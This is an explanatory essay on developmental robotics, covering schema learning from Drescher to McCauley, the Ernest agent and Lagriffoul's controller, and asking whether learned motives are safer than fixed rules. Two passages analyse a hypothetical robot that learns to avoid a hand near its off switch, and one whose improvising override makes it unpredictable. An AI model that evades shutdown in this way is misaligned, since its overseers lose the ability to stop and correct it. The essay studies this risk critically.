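# Developmental and self-motivated robots: can motives a robot acquires for itself make it safer than fixed rules?

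## What does it mean for a robot to develop its own motives?

Developmental robotics is the design of robots that acquire skills and concepts step by step through their own bodily experience, as children do. The designer provides a body, some senses, a stock of simple movements, a few drives and a procedure for learning. The designer does not provide the tasks, or tries not to. The field sits between engineering and developmental psychology, and the traffic runs both ways: Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, describe engineers who study infants in order to build better robots, and scientists who build robots in order to test theories about infants. (A scientist can damage a robot's senses on purpose to see how its development goes wrong. Nobody can do that to a baby.)

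A robot that develops its own motives ends up pursuing goals that nobody specified. This may be a reason for worry, but some researchers hope a robot that has learned what to seek and what to avoid will cope with a human household better than one that follows a list of rules.

A robot that looks after an elderly man at home could follow a written list of prohibitions, such as never touching a lit stove, never blocking a doorway, and never giving medicine outside the set hours. Yale Scientific uses the case of such a man refusing his pills to show where these lists work. As long as the robot senses little and decides little, its designers can think through the situations it will meet and program a response to each.

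The second robot has no list. It starts with drives to keep its battery charged and avoid collisions, and perhaps a built-in liking for calm voices. It has no concept of medicine. Over some months it learns that the hallway leads to the charger and that moving fast near the man tends to be followed by shouting, so it begins to slow down around him without being told to. When he refuses the pills, it does whatever its experience has taught it to prefer. It fails when it has learned the wrong lesson or none at all, whereas the first robot fails when its list has a gap.

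### From Piaget to the iCub

In 1950, before developmental robotics existed as a field, Alan Turing suggested that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it (Johnston, 2023, *The Construction of Reality in an AI*). The psychology came from Jean Piaget, whose constructivism holds that a child is born with very little mental structure and builds the rest by acting on the world. The basic unit of this structure is the schema, a repeatable pattern of action. A baby who can shake a rattle will also shake a spoon, fitting it into an existing schema (assimilation). When the baby shakes a full cup and gets wet, the old schema has to change or a new one has to form (accommodation).

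Roboticists turned the schema into a unit of knowledge that records what result an action tends to have in a given context. Johnston credits Gary Drescher with the representative version, from around 1990. One of Drescher's schemas might record that if the hand is visible at one position and the robot moves it backward, the hand will be visible at another.

A second root is behaviour-based robotics. Classical artificial intelligence treated the body as an output device for a mind that reasoned over symbols. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a simple system in a complex world could behave well without a full internal model, because it could always look again. Lungarella and colleagues see the move from there to developmental robotics as a small conceptual step, because if behaviour comes from a body acting in the world, it can be allowed to grow from simple to complex. But even designers who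 worked from the bottom up usually fixed the robot's task beforehand, as Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005) point out in *Bringing up robot*. Developmental robotics tries to drop that assumption as well.

The field took shape around 2000. coNNectionS (2003) dates the first serious attention to the late 1990s, with the robots SAIL and Darwin V. In January 2001, *Science* published the field's manifesto, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, by Weng, McClelland and colleagues. They wrote that an engineer traditionally starts from a task, designs a representation for it and programs the machine to carry it out. In their method, the engineer designs a body and a "developmental program" and switches the robot on, and people then raise it by interacting with it in real time. The programmer cannot build in the tasks without knowing what the robot's future owners will teach it.

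Later that year a workshop in Lund, Sweden, started the neighbouring field of epigenetic robotics. Zlatev and Balkenius (2001), in *Introduction*, took the word "epigenetic" from Piaget, who used it for development that depends mainly on interaction with the environment and less on genes. They thought Piaget had paid too little attention to other people, so they added the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's emphasis on social interaction.

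The best-known body for such work is the iCub, a humanoid robot developed in a project funded by the European Commission. In *The iCub Cognitive Architecture*, Vernon, Metta and Sandini say it is 94 centimetres tall, about the height of a three-year-old, and has 53 independently controlled movements, 18 of them in the hands. It can see, hear and touch, and its designers meant it to crawl and sit up. They gave it a childlike shape because, in their view, a robot understands the world through what its body can do in it, so its understanding can be compatible with ours only if its body is.

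Researchers have not settled on a standard design. Meeden and Blank (2006), in *Introduction to developmental robotics*, described how to implement a developmental system as an open question. Seventeen years later, Johnston listed schemas that researchers had built as rules, finite state machines, neural networks and physics simulators, among other things, and ended by previewing another framework. The field's main journal changed its name in 2016 from *Autonomous Mental Development* to *Cognitive and Developmental Systems*, and Johnston counts at least half a dozen labels for what he considers the same project. This suggests that by the mid-2020s the field was a collection of research prototypes with a shared aim.

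### Drives, rewards and the choice of what to do next

A robot that can do several things needs a way to choose what to do next, which roboticists call action selection. For example, if its battery is nearly flat and someone calls its name, it can head for the charger or turn to the speaker. In the iCub design, the basic skills run side by side, and a circuit loosely modelled on the basal ganglia (a part of the brain involved in choosing movements) stops inhibiting one of them. Vernon and colleagues left open what should make one skill more pressing than another, which is more or less the question of motivation.

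The designer gives the robot a set of primitive drives, which are motives fixed before it is switched on. The usual example is keeping the battery charged. The robot has to learn the rest, most commonly through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going, rather than correct answers. SAIL's rewards came from a human sitter, who let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button depending on what it did.

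Reward alone would make for a very short-sighted robot, since most actions earn nothing at the time. Reinforcement learning deals with this by estimating the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Take a robot that earns 1 on reaching its charger and 0 for every other move, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by γ = 0.9. The hall, one step from the charger, is worth 1. The kitchen, two steps away, is worth 0.9, and the bedroom, three steps away, 0.81. The robot does not know these figures at first. It starts with zeros and, after each move from a place s to the next place s′, corrects its estimate V by the rule

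V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward it just received and α is the size of the correction. With α = 0.5, the first trip from bedroom to charger changes only the hall, which rises to 0.5. On the second trip the kitchen rises to 0.225 and the hall to 0.75. The bedroom has to wait for the third.

Value then spreads backwards from the charger to the hall, so the robot heads for the hall even though nothing there charges it. The hall has become a learned goal, which is a state the robot comes to seek or avoid because experience has linked it to a primitive drive. McCauley (2005), in *An Embodied Mechanism for Autonomous Action Selection and Dynamic Motivation*, makes the same point about babies. Evolution equips a baby with pleasure, pain and fear, but the baby still has to learn which states, neutral in themselves, make pleasure or pain more likely later. McCauley tries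 to give a robot that ability with his neural schema mechanism, a network that learns both what actions do and which of their results to pursue.

A robot's reward can come from its own learning, for instance from surprise, rather than from a person pressing a button or from a battery gauge. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation. A robot rewarded for surprise will repeat an action until the result stops being new, and then move on.

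The motives such a robot develops are only partly its own, because a person chose its drives and learning rule. Even Blank and colleagues, who want a robot with no assigned task, build in reflexes for wandering and avoiding obstacles. But nobody chose the particular things the robot ends up pursuing, which depend on its body, its surroundings and the order in which things happened to it. A deeper dispute is whether such a machine has goals at all or people merely describe it that way, which Zlatev and Balkenius listed among the controversies of the Lund workshop. The answer seems to matter little for safety, because a robot that steers away from the person reaching for its off switch is a problem under either description.

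### Asimov's laws and machine ethics

The most famous alternative to motives a robot develops for itself is a set of fixed rules from fiction. Isaac Asimov, with the editor John W. Campbell, formulated three laws for robots in 1940, which first appeared in print in the short story "Runaround". Clarke (1993) quotes them in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a person, or let anyone "come to harm" by failing to act. Under the Second, it "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law. Under the Third, it "must protect its own existence" as far as the first two laws permit.

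In Asimov's stories, engineers build the laws into the robots' brains, so a robot cannot break them the way a citizen can break a country's laws. Asimov admitted that he left the laws ambiguous enough to supply plots, and Clarke found many ambiguities in them. Still, Clarke thought the laws had some influence on working roboticists, perhaps only subconsciously.

Machine ethics, the study of how to make a machine's conduct morally acceptable, calls this approach "bottom-up". A bottom-up designer lets conduct arise from drives, learning and interaction, while a "top-down" designer states principles and makes the robot apply them. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2010) recalls that he began by asking whether one could compute an ethical theory such as Immanuel Kant's, which rests on duty, or Jeremy Bentham's, which rests on the sum of happiness.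 That became the top-down approach of *Moral Machines*, his book with Wendell Wallach. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists artificial evolution and machine learning as the bottom-up methods and adds hybrids of the two approaches. A hybrid robot might learn its manners from the family it lives with but check every plan against a short list of prohibitions. *Artificial Morality*, an earlier article by Allen, Smit and Wallach, uses the same three labels in its subtitle.

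Wallach and Allen count a machine as moral if it adjusts its behaviour in light of the harm it may do or the duties it may neglect, even if it is not conscious. This standard is useful here because one can test it by watching the robot.

### Three meanings of "safer"

People who call one design safer than another can mean that it harms people less, that its behavior is easier to predict, or that it is easier to correct when it goes wrong. A design can easily be safer in one of these senses without being safer in another.

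A robot that freezes whenever a person comes within two metres is very predictable and simple to correct, since an engineer can just change the distance. But it will also stay frozen beside a man who has fallen and cannot reach the phone. A robot that learned to slow down near people might serve him better, though its caution depends on thousands of learned values, and an engineer may have no better way to find out how it will behave near a staircase than to put it near one. Meeden and Blank ask how anyone can judge the success of a system with no preset task, and they suggest that the question may not matter in the long run, but it matters a good deal to a household that keeps such a robot near its stairs.

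A robot can become harder to correct in a less obvious way. Suppose that every time someone switches the second robot off, it restarts with a flat battery. The rule that made the hall attractive will then lead the robot to avoid a hand near the switch. The robot will be harder to stop, even though it is no more violent and an observer could learn to predict the dodge.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends top-down design for settings where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial, but leaves open which approach suits other settings.

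### The case for raising a robot

Supporters of the bottom-up approach start from the limits of hand-written instructions. Meeden and Blank write that the intelligence in a directly programmed robot belongs to the engineer, and that the robot tends to break down in situations the engineer did not foresee. Many such situations arise in a home. In *Developmental Robots*, Weng and Zhang consider it extremely hard to program a robot to act properly in an unfamiliar human environment, and hardest for a humanoid, which needs many joints and sensors to work safely among people. They conclude that if no one can write all the necessary instructions, the robot should be able to learn.

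Someone who writes a rule about "picking up" an object relies on what picking up is like for someone with human hands. Blank and colleagues call this anthropomorphic bias and want the robot to form categories that fit its own sensors and motors. In their view, rules written in human concepts will go wrong in ways the rule writers cannot see.

Upbringing itself also appeals to some researchers. Weng and colleagues expect people to train such robots through ordinary human communication and to keep supervising them as they grow more capable, so correction would be part of daily life and would not require a programmer. Johnston goes further and calls the approach a promising way to align machines with human sensibilities and give them common sense. In a thesis on moral machines, Stenseke argues that morality in particular should develop from the bottom up, and proposes a framework based on virtue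 ethics, which puts character before rules.

Among supporters of the approach, Meeden and Blank expect a robot with an unfamiliar body to develop concepts quite unlike ours, and they present this as a strength. But Johnston, also a supporter, hopes that robots will share our sensibilities, which seems to require concepts closer to ours. The iCub's designers at least partly address this conflict by giving the robot a child's body and letting it grow up among people.

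## How does a neural schema mechanism learn what to do and what to want?

Lee McCauley's neural schema mechanism extends Gary Drescher's work from the 1980s on how a machine could learn what its actions do. McCauley's account of motives is hard to understand without Drescher's account of facts, which has also been better tested.

### Drescher's simulated infant

Drescher (1987), in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, proposed a program that would retrace part of an infant's development, including the gradual discovery that objects continue to exist when the infant cannot perceive them. He had only a partial implementation then, but later ran a much larger one. Ramstad (1993) rebuilt most of the larger implementation from Drescher's thesis and book, and describes it in detail in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*.

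The infant lives on a grid of 7 by 7 squares. It has a fixed body, one hand that can reach a 3-by-3 area, and an eye that sees a 5-by-5 area. Two nearby objects change position about every 200 time steps. The infant has ten actions, which move the hand or the eye by one square, close the hand, or open it. Everything it senses is represented by about 140 on/off signals, called items, such as one for whether something is touching the left edge of the hand. The program starts with no information about which items are related to which actions.

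A schema in this program is only a prediction, not an instruction to act. It can be wrong most of the time, so each schema has a reliability, which is how often its result has followed when its context held and the infant took the action.

The program starts with ten "bare" schemas, one for each action, with an empty context and an empty result. It builds the others by a procedure that Drescher called marginal attribution, which compares how often an item switches on after one action with how often it switches on after any other. A program that looked only for reliable effects would miss what grasping can do, because closing the hand on a random square usually catches nothing. But if one grasp in fifty ends with the infant holding something, and other actions hardly ever do, Drescher's program creates a new schema in which grasping leads to holding.

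This new schema is nearly always wrong. The program then checks which items make it succeed more often, finds touch on the left edge of the hand, and adds a more specific schema with that item as its context. The parent stays in memory but stops collecting statistics on the cases that its offspring covers. Looking for the result first and the context afterwards greatly reduces the search, because with 140 items, each of which a context could require to be on, require to be off, or ignore, every action has more than 10^66 possible contexts.

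Some facts about the grid do not correspond to any item. If the infant looks away from an object, nothing it senses indicates that the object is still there. Drescher's solution uses schemas that are unreliable overall but reliable just after they have succeeded. Looking left might reveal a certain object only a quarter of the time, because the object moves among four positions. But if looking left revealed it a moment ago, looking left again will almost certainly reveal it now. When the program finds a schema with this pattern, it creates a "synthetic item", which is on whenever there is evidence that the schema would succeed. If no fresh evidence arrives within the usual time, the item's state becomes unknown. The infant acquires something like the concept of an object in a place, defined entirely by what would happen if it looked.

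Drescher's program learned to grasp, to move its hand and eye from square to square, to expect to see its hand where it had moved it, and to bring an object to the centre of its view. It could also define an action by its outcome, such as getting the hand to a given square, and achieve that outcome through whatever chain of schemas worked from the current position. A run took about a day on more than four thousand processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel computer. Ramstad's simplified version took just over two days on an ordinary workstation. It confirmed the main results, and he concluded that they came from Drescher's published ideas rather than from some detail of the original programming.

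That confirmation covers only what the program learned about the world, not its motives. Drescher did include motives, and his program was supposed to value a state partly for what the infant could easily reach from there. But neither his thesis nor his book analysed how well the program reached valued states, so Ramstad left value out and had his version choose actions at random.

### Learning less per step

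At every step, Drescher's program compared all of its items with all of its schemas, so it slowed down as its knowledge grew. Foner and Maes (1994), in *Paying Attention to What's Important*, wrote that it became unusably slow just when it knew enough to make useful decisions. To speed it up, they made the program update its statistics only for items that had changed in the last two steps, and only in the bare schemas and those that refer to a recently changed item. When deciding whether to create a new schema, the revised program checks only items that changed in the last step and schemas whose statistics it has just updated.

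Over 5,000 steps, the original method made 1,066 million passes through its inner loops and produced 1,756 schemas, of which 993 were reliable. The most selective method made 13 million passes and produced 1,134 schemas, of which 398 were reliable. It therefore did about an eightieth of the computing and produced 40 per cent as many reliable schemas. Foner and Maes estimated that it would need roughly twice as many steps to gain the same knowledge, which they considered a small drawback. Extra steps matter little in a simulation, but for a robot in a house, each one is another trial action that could affect furniture or people. The computing that the selective method saves has also become cheaper since 1994.

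They also checked whether the selective program had missed anything important by trying to chain reliable schemas from a starting position to a simple goal, such as centring the eye on the hand. Each schema's result had to supply the next one's context. Once the program had between 1,000 and 5,000 schemas, this worked from most starting positions, in close to the fewest possible moves.

Ramstad considers it an advantage that a person can read a schema directly, which is much harder with the connections in a neural network. This should make a schema robot easier to predict. But Foner and Maes got more than 7,000 schemas from runs of ten or twenty thousand steps in a world of 49 squares, and they found inspecting them by hand tedious and error-prone. The exact schemas also differed from run to run, although the general types were much the same. An engineer could look up what one robot's schemas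 predict will happen when it closes its hand, but would have to check again for the next robot.

### Two flows through a network

McCauley turned Drescher's collection of schemas into a network of nodes and links. Item nodes stand for states of the world. A sensor sets an item's activation between −1 and 1, and thresholds turn this number into on, off or unknown. Action nodes stand for movements, from single motor commands to learned skills such as riding a bicycle. An action node fires only when a schema node triggers it, and each schema node has exactly one action. Goal nodes hold the robot's motives.

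As in Drescher's program, the robot starts with bare schemas and chooses among them at random. After each action, an attention process links the schema that just ran to the items that just changed, and the new links start to keep statistics. If an item switches on after the action more often than it switches off, the link has a high positive relevance. The statistics exclude occasions when the item does not change. Once the relevance is significantly positive or negative, the network copies the schema and gives the copy that item as its result. The network then looks for contexts in a similar way.

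McCauley distinguishes relevance from reliability, the probability that a schema's whole result will follow when its context holds and the robot takes the action. An action can be highly relevant to a result that it seldom produces. Relevance determines which schemas are created, while reliability helps determine how much influence they have.

Two quantities then flow through the network in opposite directions. Activation starts from the items that describe the present situation and flows forwards, through context links to the schemas those items make possible, and through result links to the items those schemas would bring about. Desirability starts from the goals and flows backwards, from a wanted item to the schemas that produce it, and from those schemas to the items in their contexts. It is strongest close to the goal. McCauley's 2002 paper *Neural Schemas* called desirability "resistance",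 a metaphor from electricity, but reversed the sign so that a wanted state had positive resistance. He had renamed it by 2005 without changing the mechanism.

The total activation in the network cannot exceed half the number of nodes. In a network of 40 nodes, the limit is 20, so if the total climbs to 25, every node's activation shrinks to four-fifths of its value. McCauley speculated that a lower limit, such as a quarter of the number of nodes, might encourage more abstract thinking because the network could then keep only a few nodes highly active, and he hoped these would be the more general ones.

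On each cycle, the robot normally runs the schema with the highest activation among those whose context is satisfied. Desirability changes the weights on the links, so schemas that lead toward a goal collect more activation than others in the same situation. It also directly affects which schema the network selects.

The designer gives each primitive goal node a fixed desirability, but the node sends out more or less of it depending on the robot's current condition. A drive like hunger is therefore always active, at varying strength. McCauley writes that when the need is high, the robot may pursue the goal single-mindedly, and that once the robot has satisfied the need, the goal has almost no effect on what it does.

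### How the robot comes to want something new

McCauley describes these flows in words, without formulas, so the numbers and arithmetic in the following example are invented.

A small wheeled robot is in a room where a lamp hangs above a charging mat. The robot can turn, drive forward and reverse. Its items include "wall on the left", "lamp ahead" and "charging", and its only primitive goal is charging.

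While it is still moving at random, the robot drives forward 100 times. "Charging" switches on after 12 of these moves and off after 3, when the robot rolls across the mat and off the other side. The relevance is positive, so the network creates a schema in which driving forward leads to charging, with a reliability of 0.12. The robot reaches the mat on 9 of the 10 moves when the lamp is ahead, but on only 3 of the other 90. The network therefore adds a schema with "lamp ahead" as its context and a reliability of 0.9. In the same way, the robot learns that turning with a wall on its left brings the lamp into view 8 times out of 10.

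Now the battery runs low, and the charging goal sends out a desirability of 1. Suppose that each schema passes desirability back after multiplying it by its own reliability:

| Step backwards from the goal | Desirability |
|---|---|
| Charging | 1.00 |
| Drive forward when the lamp is ahead | 1.00 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| Lamp ahead | 0.90 |
| Turn when there is a wall on the left | 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Wall on the left | 0.72 |

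The robot is standing with a wall on its left and no lamp in view, so it cannot use the schema for driving to the mat. It can turn or reverse, but reversing leads nowhere useful. Activation reaches both schemas from "wall on the left" through links with a basic weight of 0.5. If desirability d raises this weight to 0.5 × (1 + d), turning receives 0.86 and reversing receives 0.5. The robot turns and sees the lamp. The schema for driving forward now applies, and the robot drives to the mat.

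Up to this point "lamp ahead" is only a step on a route. It can become a goal itself because the network creates a new goal node whenever a new schema has a result that no earlier schema had. So when the robot learned that turning brings the lamp into view, it also acquired a goal node for "lamp ahead". The node does not yet indicate whether the robot should seek the lamp or avoid it. McCauley settles this with what he calls delegated desirability. The node keeps track of the most desirable schema available to the robot when the state holds, and of the most desirable one available when it does not. The value of the new goal is a function of the difference:

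delegated desirability = f(best available when the state holds − best available when it does not)

When the lamp is ahead, the best available schema is worth 0.90. Suppose that when the lamp is not ahead, half the time there is a wall on the robot's left, and the best schema is worth 0.72. The other half, the robot has nothing useful to do, which is worth 0. The average without the lamp ahead is 0.36. Having the lamp ahead is worth 0.54 more, so the robot comes to seek the sight of it.

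The same arithmetic can also produce negative values. Under the sofa, the robot can't see the lamp and has no schema that leads to the mat, so the best value available to it is 0. If the average elsewhere is 0.45, being under the sofa gets a value of −0.45. The robot starts to avoid going there, even though it has never been harmed there.

Delegated desirability differs a little from the reinforcement learning described earlier, in which a place such as the hall gained value from the reward that followed it. A state's delegated desirability also depends on how the state compares with the robot's alternatives. If the robot later learned to reach the mat just as reliably by following the walls, the sight of the lamp would lose most of its appeal, even though driving towards it still worked as well as before. Learned goals would therefore stay roughly in line with what is useful to the robot,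 but they would be difficult to foresee because the value of each goal depends on everything else the robot has learned to do.

A person in the room gets a value in the same way. If the old man often lifts the robot onto its mat, "man nearby" becomes something to seek, and if he often stands between the robot and the lamp, it becomes something to avoid. The man's own welfare doesn't affect either value. The obvious way for a designer to prohibit hurting him is to add a primitive goal node with a negative value for it, but the robot would need an item that reliably detects when he is hurt.

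McCauley puts one limit on learned goals. A goal that belongs to a learned action sends out desirability only for about as long as that action should take, unless the robot keeps selecting it. This should keep the robot from fixating on one goal.

### Acting on a broadcast

The network has another way of choosing a schema, which McCauley took from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In Baars's global workspace theory, the mind consists of many small unconscious processes that compete to put information into a shared workspace, which sends that information to all the other processes in case one of them can help. McCauley writes "consciousness" in quotation marks throughout and says he does not believe his system is really conscious.

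Every node except the action nodes receives an attention score. The first part of the score, which McCauley calls the slope, is

slope = |average change in activation over the last five cycles| + k × |desirability|

where k sets the balance between novelty and usefulness. Linked nodes then pass some of their own score along, which gives the robot a sort of train of thought. Foner and Maes had based attention on change alone and left goals for later work, so the second term is McCauley's addition to their idea. Since it uses the absolute value, a state that the robot strongly wants to avoid attracts as much attention as one that it strongly wants.

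The network links the highest-scoring nodes to one another so that it can learn how they are related. It also broadcasts their items to all the schemas. Any schema whose result includes one of those items gets a boost in proportion to how much of its result the broadcast contains. It also gets a flag that allows it to run even if its context isn't satisfied.

Suppose the charging robot is in the middle of the room with a low battery. There is no wall on its left, so the usual condition for its schema for turning towards the lamp is missing. But "lamp ahead" is now highly desirable and is likely to be part of the broadcast. The turning schema responds because the lamp is its result, and the robot may turn anyway. If the lamp comes into view, the robot has evidence that the turn does not require a wall.

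McCauley says that in most situations the robot would have chosen the same actions without the broadcast. When there is no clear path to a goal, the broadcast lets the robot try something that might work and learn from the outcome. This is the most worrying part of the design for safety. The override matters most when a need is strong and the robot has no tested way of meeting it, so the robot is most likely to improvise when it knows least about what will happen. Someone who had read all its schemas and expected it to respect their contexts would then predict the wrong action.

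### What McCauley tested

The evidence for all this is thin. McCauley shows the early stages of one network, built for Wumpus World, a textbook toy problem in which an agent explores a cave of square rooms while avoiding pits and a monster. He claims in general terms that the mechanism chose reasonable actions more often than chance in situations it did not fully know, and that it pursued several goals at once in a way that reduced its own risk. He doesn't give scores, the number of runs or a comparison with another method. In 2002 he wrote that a direct comparison was difficult and that he had not yet attempted one.

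The claim about risk concerns danger to the agent itself, not to people. A robot that learns to avoid pits has shown that it can learn to protect itself. Whether it would also learn to protect someone else depends on whether that person's injury affects one of its drives. The work did not test this, because there was nobody else in the cave who could be injured.

McCauley reports two weaknesses. The network learned more slowly than he had hoped, and perhaps more slowly than other methods would. It also slowed down noticeably as it grew, even in a small environment. He called scalability a serious issue, though he had not pushed the network to the point of failure. By 2005 he planned to put the mechanism into a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, first in simulation and then in reality. He expected the Khepera to have too few sensors for the scaling problem to appear, but thought their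 noise might cause other trouble. The experiment would have tested whether the mechanism can control a real robot, but not whether it can handle an environment as complex as a house.

Other researchers have put schema learning into physical robots, though with different mechanisms. *Intrinsically motivated developmental learning of communication in robotic agents* (Sheldon, 2012) used a six-jointed Adept arm and an iCub. After a few examples of touching objects in particular places, Sheldon's system forms a general schema for touching an object anywhere, whereas Drescher's infant had to learn about each square separately. When an object was out of reach, the robot's attempt to touch it looked like pointing, and someone moved the object closer. The robot stored this as a schema in which pointing brings an object within reach. Given the target of holding a distant object, the iCub chained pointing,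 touching and grasping, and it coped when the object ended up somewhere unexpected.

Sheldon's results are encouraging for learning on a real body. They show that a schema learner can learn from ordinary experience that people are useful. They do not test delegated desirability, because Sheldon supplied the targets himself in the planning experiments.

### The toad and the predator

The phrase "neural schema" also has an older and quite different use that goes back to the brain theorist Michael Arbib. In his tradition, a schema is a unit of behaviour, such as approaching prey, that runs alongside other units and competes or cooperates with them. In *A Neural Schema Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Weitzenfeld, Arkin and colleagues based such units on studies of toads and praying mantises, and implemented some as neural networks modelled on the animal's nervous system.

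The main example is a toad sitting 20 centimetres from a fence, with its prey 10 centimetres beyond the fence. If the fence is 10 centimetres wide, the toad goes straight for the edge. If it is 20 centimetres wide, the toad heads for a gap between the posts, fails to get through, backs up and tries again until it can see the end of the fence. In the simulation, the prey attracts the robot and the fence repels it, and the robot heads in the direction where the combined pull is strongest. Each bump makes the gaps less attractive, so the robot gradually moves sideways and around the fence.

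A robot of this kind adapts, but it does not acquire goals in McCauley's sense. The designers decided that it would approach prey and avoid obstacles, and experience only adjusts the balance between the two. This makes it easier to predict what the robot will pursue, but the robot cannot learn for itself that something new in its surroundings is worth seeking.

Researchers continued to build on Drescher's version as well. *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* (Lagriffoul, 2022) reviews several of the successors, but not McCauley's mechanism. In CLASM, for example, Chaput and colleagues replaced Drescher's computationally demanding statistics with a neural network that groups similar inputs, and used the result on a foraging robot. Georgeon and Ritter's agents value their actions based on their own past experience.

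Lagriffoul thinks developmental robotics has a problem of method and has not made significant progress compared with mainstream robotics, which has been able to draw on deep learning. Researchers broadly agree on how to model a schema, but not on how schemas develop. Piaget's theory is too vague to settle the question and neuroscience has little to offer, so researchers tend to invent whatever mechanism suits the rest of their system. He recommends staying close to what is known about the brain until researchers understand development better.

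He has two more specific complaints. Most of these systems perceive, then choose a schema, then carry it out, and cannot change course until the action is finished. They also combine all sensory input into a single description of the world, and the number of possible descriptions grows exponentially with the number of sensors. The first complaint applies at least partly to McCauley's network, which selects one schema per cycle, although activation spreads through many nodes at once. The second applies less well, because the network's links connect individual items and never require a complete description of the world, though the network still slowed down as it grew.

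Lagriffoul's controller steers a simulated robot around a flat world with walls, prey and predators. It has 150 small models, one for each combination of 50 ranges of movement and three senses (distance to obstacles, position of the nearest prey, position of the nearest predator). Each model predicts what its sense will register after a movement in its range. A fixed system then assigns rewards to the predictions, positive for being near prey and negative for being near predators or touching walls, and the robot chooses the movement with the highest total reward.

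He compared several versions in runs of ten minutes, or about 250 actions. A robot that could switch actions in the middle of a movement collected more reward than one that had to finish the movement first. But it also switched too easily, and sometimes abandoned its prey at the last moment because a predator was approaching. A third version let the predicted rewards build up and fade over a short period before the robot acted on them, which made its decisions more consistent. These results matter for a household robot too, since a person may step in front of it after it has started to move.

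Lagriffoul also tried planning further ahead, with a version that finished each movement before choosing the next. Looking two steps ahead helped, but at three steps the accumulated prediction errors cancelled the advantage, and the computation took twenty times as long. In McCauley's network, desirability can in principle spread back along much longer chains of schemas, and errors may accumulate there too when the schemas are only moderately reliable. If failures are independent, five schemas in a row, each with a reliability of 0.8, will all succeed about a third of the time.

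Lagriffoul says his experiments are preliminary and do not validate his method. He trained the predictive models before the runs began, the robot never learned a new goal, and he had not yet committed to a developmental mechanism. He postponed that choice until after adding more senses and a second moving part to the robot and dealing with the interference he expected between them.

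## How does a robot with no assigned task decide what to do?

Once the robot in the lamp example has charged its battery, it has no other goal that would get it off the mat, where it would learn very little. To keep a robot active when it has no assigned task, researchers have tried putting a fixed value on each thing it does, adapting its controller so that it keeps moving in ways it can predict, and rewarding it for learning.

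### Putting values on actions

Georgeon and Ritter (2011), in *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition*, describe a simulated agent called Ernest that has no goal to reach. Instead, they gave each of its basic interactions a numerical value. An interaction is an action and its outcome, so moving forward and bumping into a wall are different interactions, even though both start from the same command. Moving forward is worth 5, touching an empty square is worth 0, touching a wall and turning are each worth −1, and bumping is worth −5.

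Ernest starts in a narrow circuit of squares around a central wall. It can try to move forward, turn left or right, or touch the square ahead, and after each action it receives a single bit indicating success or failure. It has no map and cannot tell one square from another.

Ernest's designers set the value of each interaction, and these values don't change, unlike desirability in McCauley's network. Ernest learns which interactions tend to follow which. It stores pairs, such as "moved forward, then bumped", and counts how often each has occurred. To choose an action, it looks up all the pairs whose first half matches what has just happened. For each match, it multiplies the pair's count by the value of the second interaction and adds the result to the score of that interaction's action. It then chooses the action with the highest total, breaking ties at random.

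In the run Georgeon and Ritter describe, Ernest touches an empty square and moves into it just before its 56th decision. One stored pair records that moving on once worked in this situation, which adds 1 × 5 to the score for moving forward. Another records a bump, which adds 1 × (−5), so moving forward scores 0. Two pairs each add −1 to turning, which scores −2. No pair applies to touching, so it gets a default score of 0. Ernest picks at random between moving and touching, moves, and hits a wall. This raises the count for the bump to 2. If the same pairs came up again, moving would score 5 − 10 = −5 and Ernest would touch the square first.

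Ernest can also build longer sequences by using a pair as half of a new pair. A sequence is worth the sum of its parts. Once it has occurred often enough (four times in this experiment), Ernest can select it as a single action. At the 72nd decision, Ernest tries this with "touch an empty square, then move forward", worth 0 + 5. It touches a wall instead and stops, which is worth −1, whereas bumping into the wall would have been worth −5. If the square ahead is free half the time, moving without touching first is worth 0 on average, and touching first is worth 2. From that decision on, Ernest touches before it moves. The program treats touching like any other action, only with a smaller penalty for failure.

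Georgeon and Ritter ran the experiment 100 times and erased Ernest's memory between runs. Without learning, the agent averaged −0.93 per step. With learning, it settled into a repeating cycle after 72 decisions on average, and then earned 1.92 per step. In 86 runs the cycle took Ernest all the way round the circuit, and in the other 14 it did not. Ernest can't tell whether a better cycle exists, and it found the best one in only 22 runs. That cycle, two moves and a turn, earns 3 per step.

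Ernest then ran a more complicated course, where it could also touch the squares on either side. It stopped bumping into walls after 67 decisions and completed its first lap after 171. It had learned to check left and then right when it touched a wall ahead, and to turn right if that side was free.

Describing Ernest as a robot with no assigned task slightly overstates its independence. Georgeon and Ritter write that the modeller chooses the values according to the behaviour he or she wants. When they gave turning a positive value, Ernest learned to spin on the spot forever. The designer does not specify a route or strategy, but the table of values directs Ernest's behaviour much as a task would.

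Good values can offset bad ones, which matters if someone wants to use the values for safety. A sequence is worth the sum of its parts, so a bump followed by two clear moves comes to 5, and Ernest can learn to accept something bad at the start of a sequence for the sake of what comes later. A designer who assigned −5 to bumping into a person would have to check that the other steps in a sequence could never make up for it.

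Agents with the same fixed values can still form different habits. In *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Georgeon and Sakellariou describe an agent in an open space with two very simple eyes, each detecting targets in a quarter-circle. Each eye adds 15 when a target comes into view and 10 when it gets closer, and subtracts 15 when it disappears. In some runs the agent went straight until it passed the target and lost sight of it, then made a U-turn and lined itself up. In others it approached in stair steps until it was aligned. Once an agent had formed one of these habits, it kept it for new targets. Georgeon and Sakellariou call this individuation and list it as a desirable property, but it means that an engineer would have to check each agent separately, as with Drescher's schemas.

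The mechanism has limits that would matter in a house. Ernest is bad at open spaces, and the agent with eyes stopped pursuing a target hidden behind a wall. Georgeon and Ritter also found that Ernest soon got stuck repeating one cycle, and suggested adding a form of boredom to break the cycle.

### Moving so that it stays active and predictable

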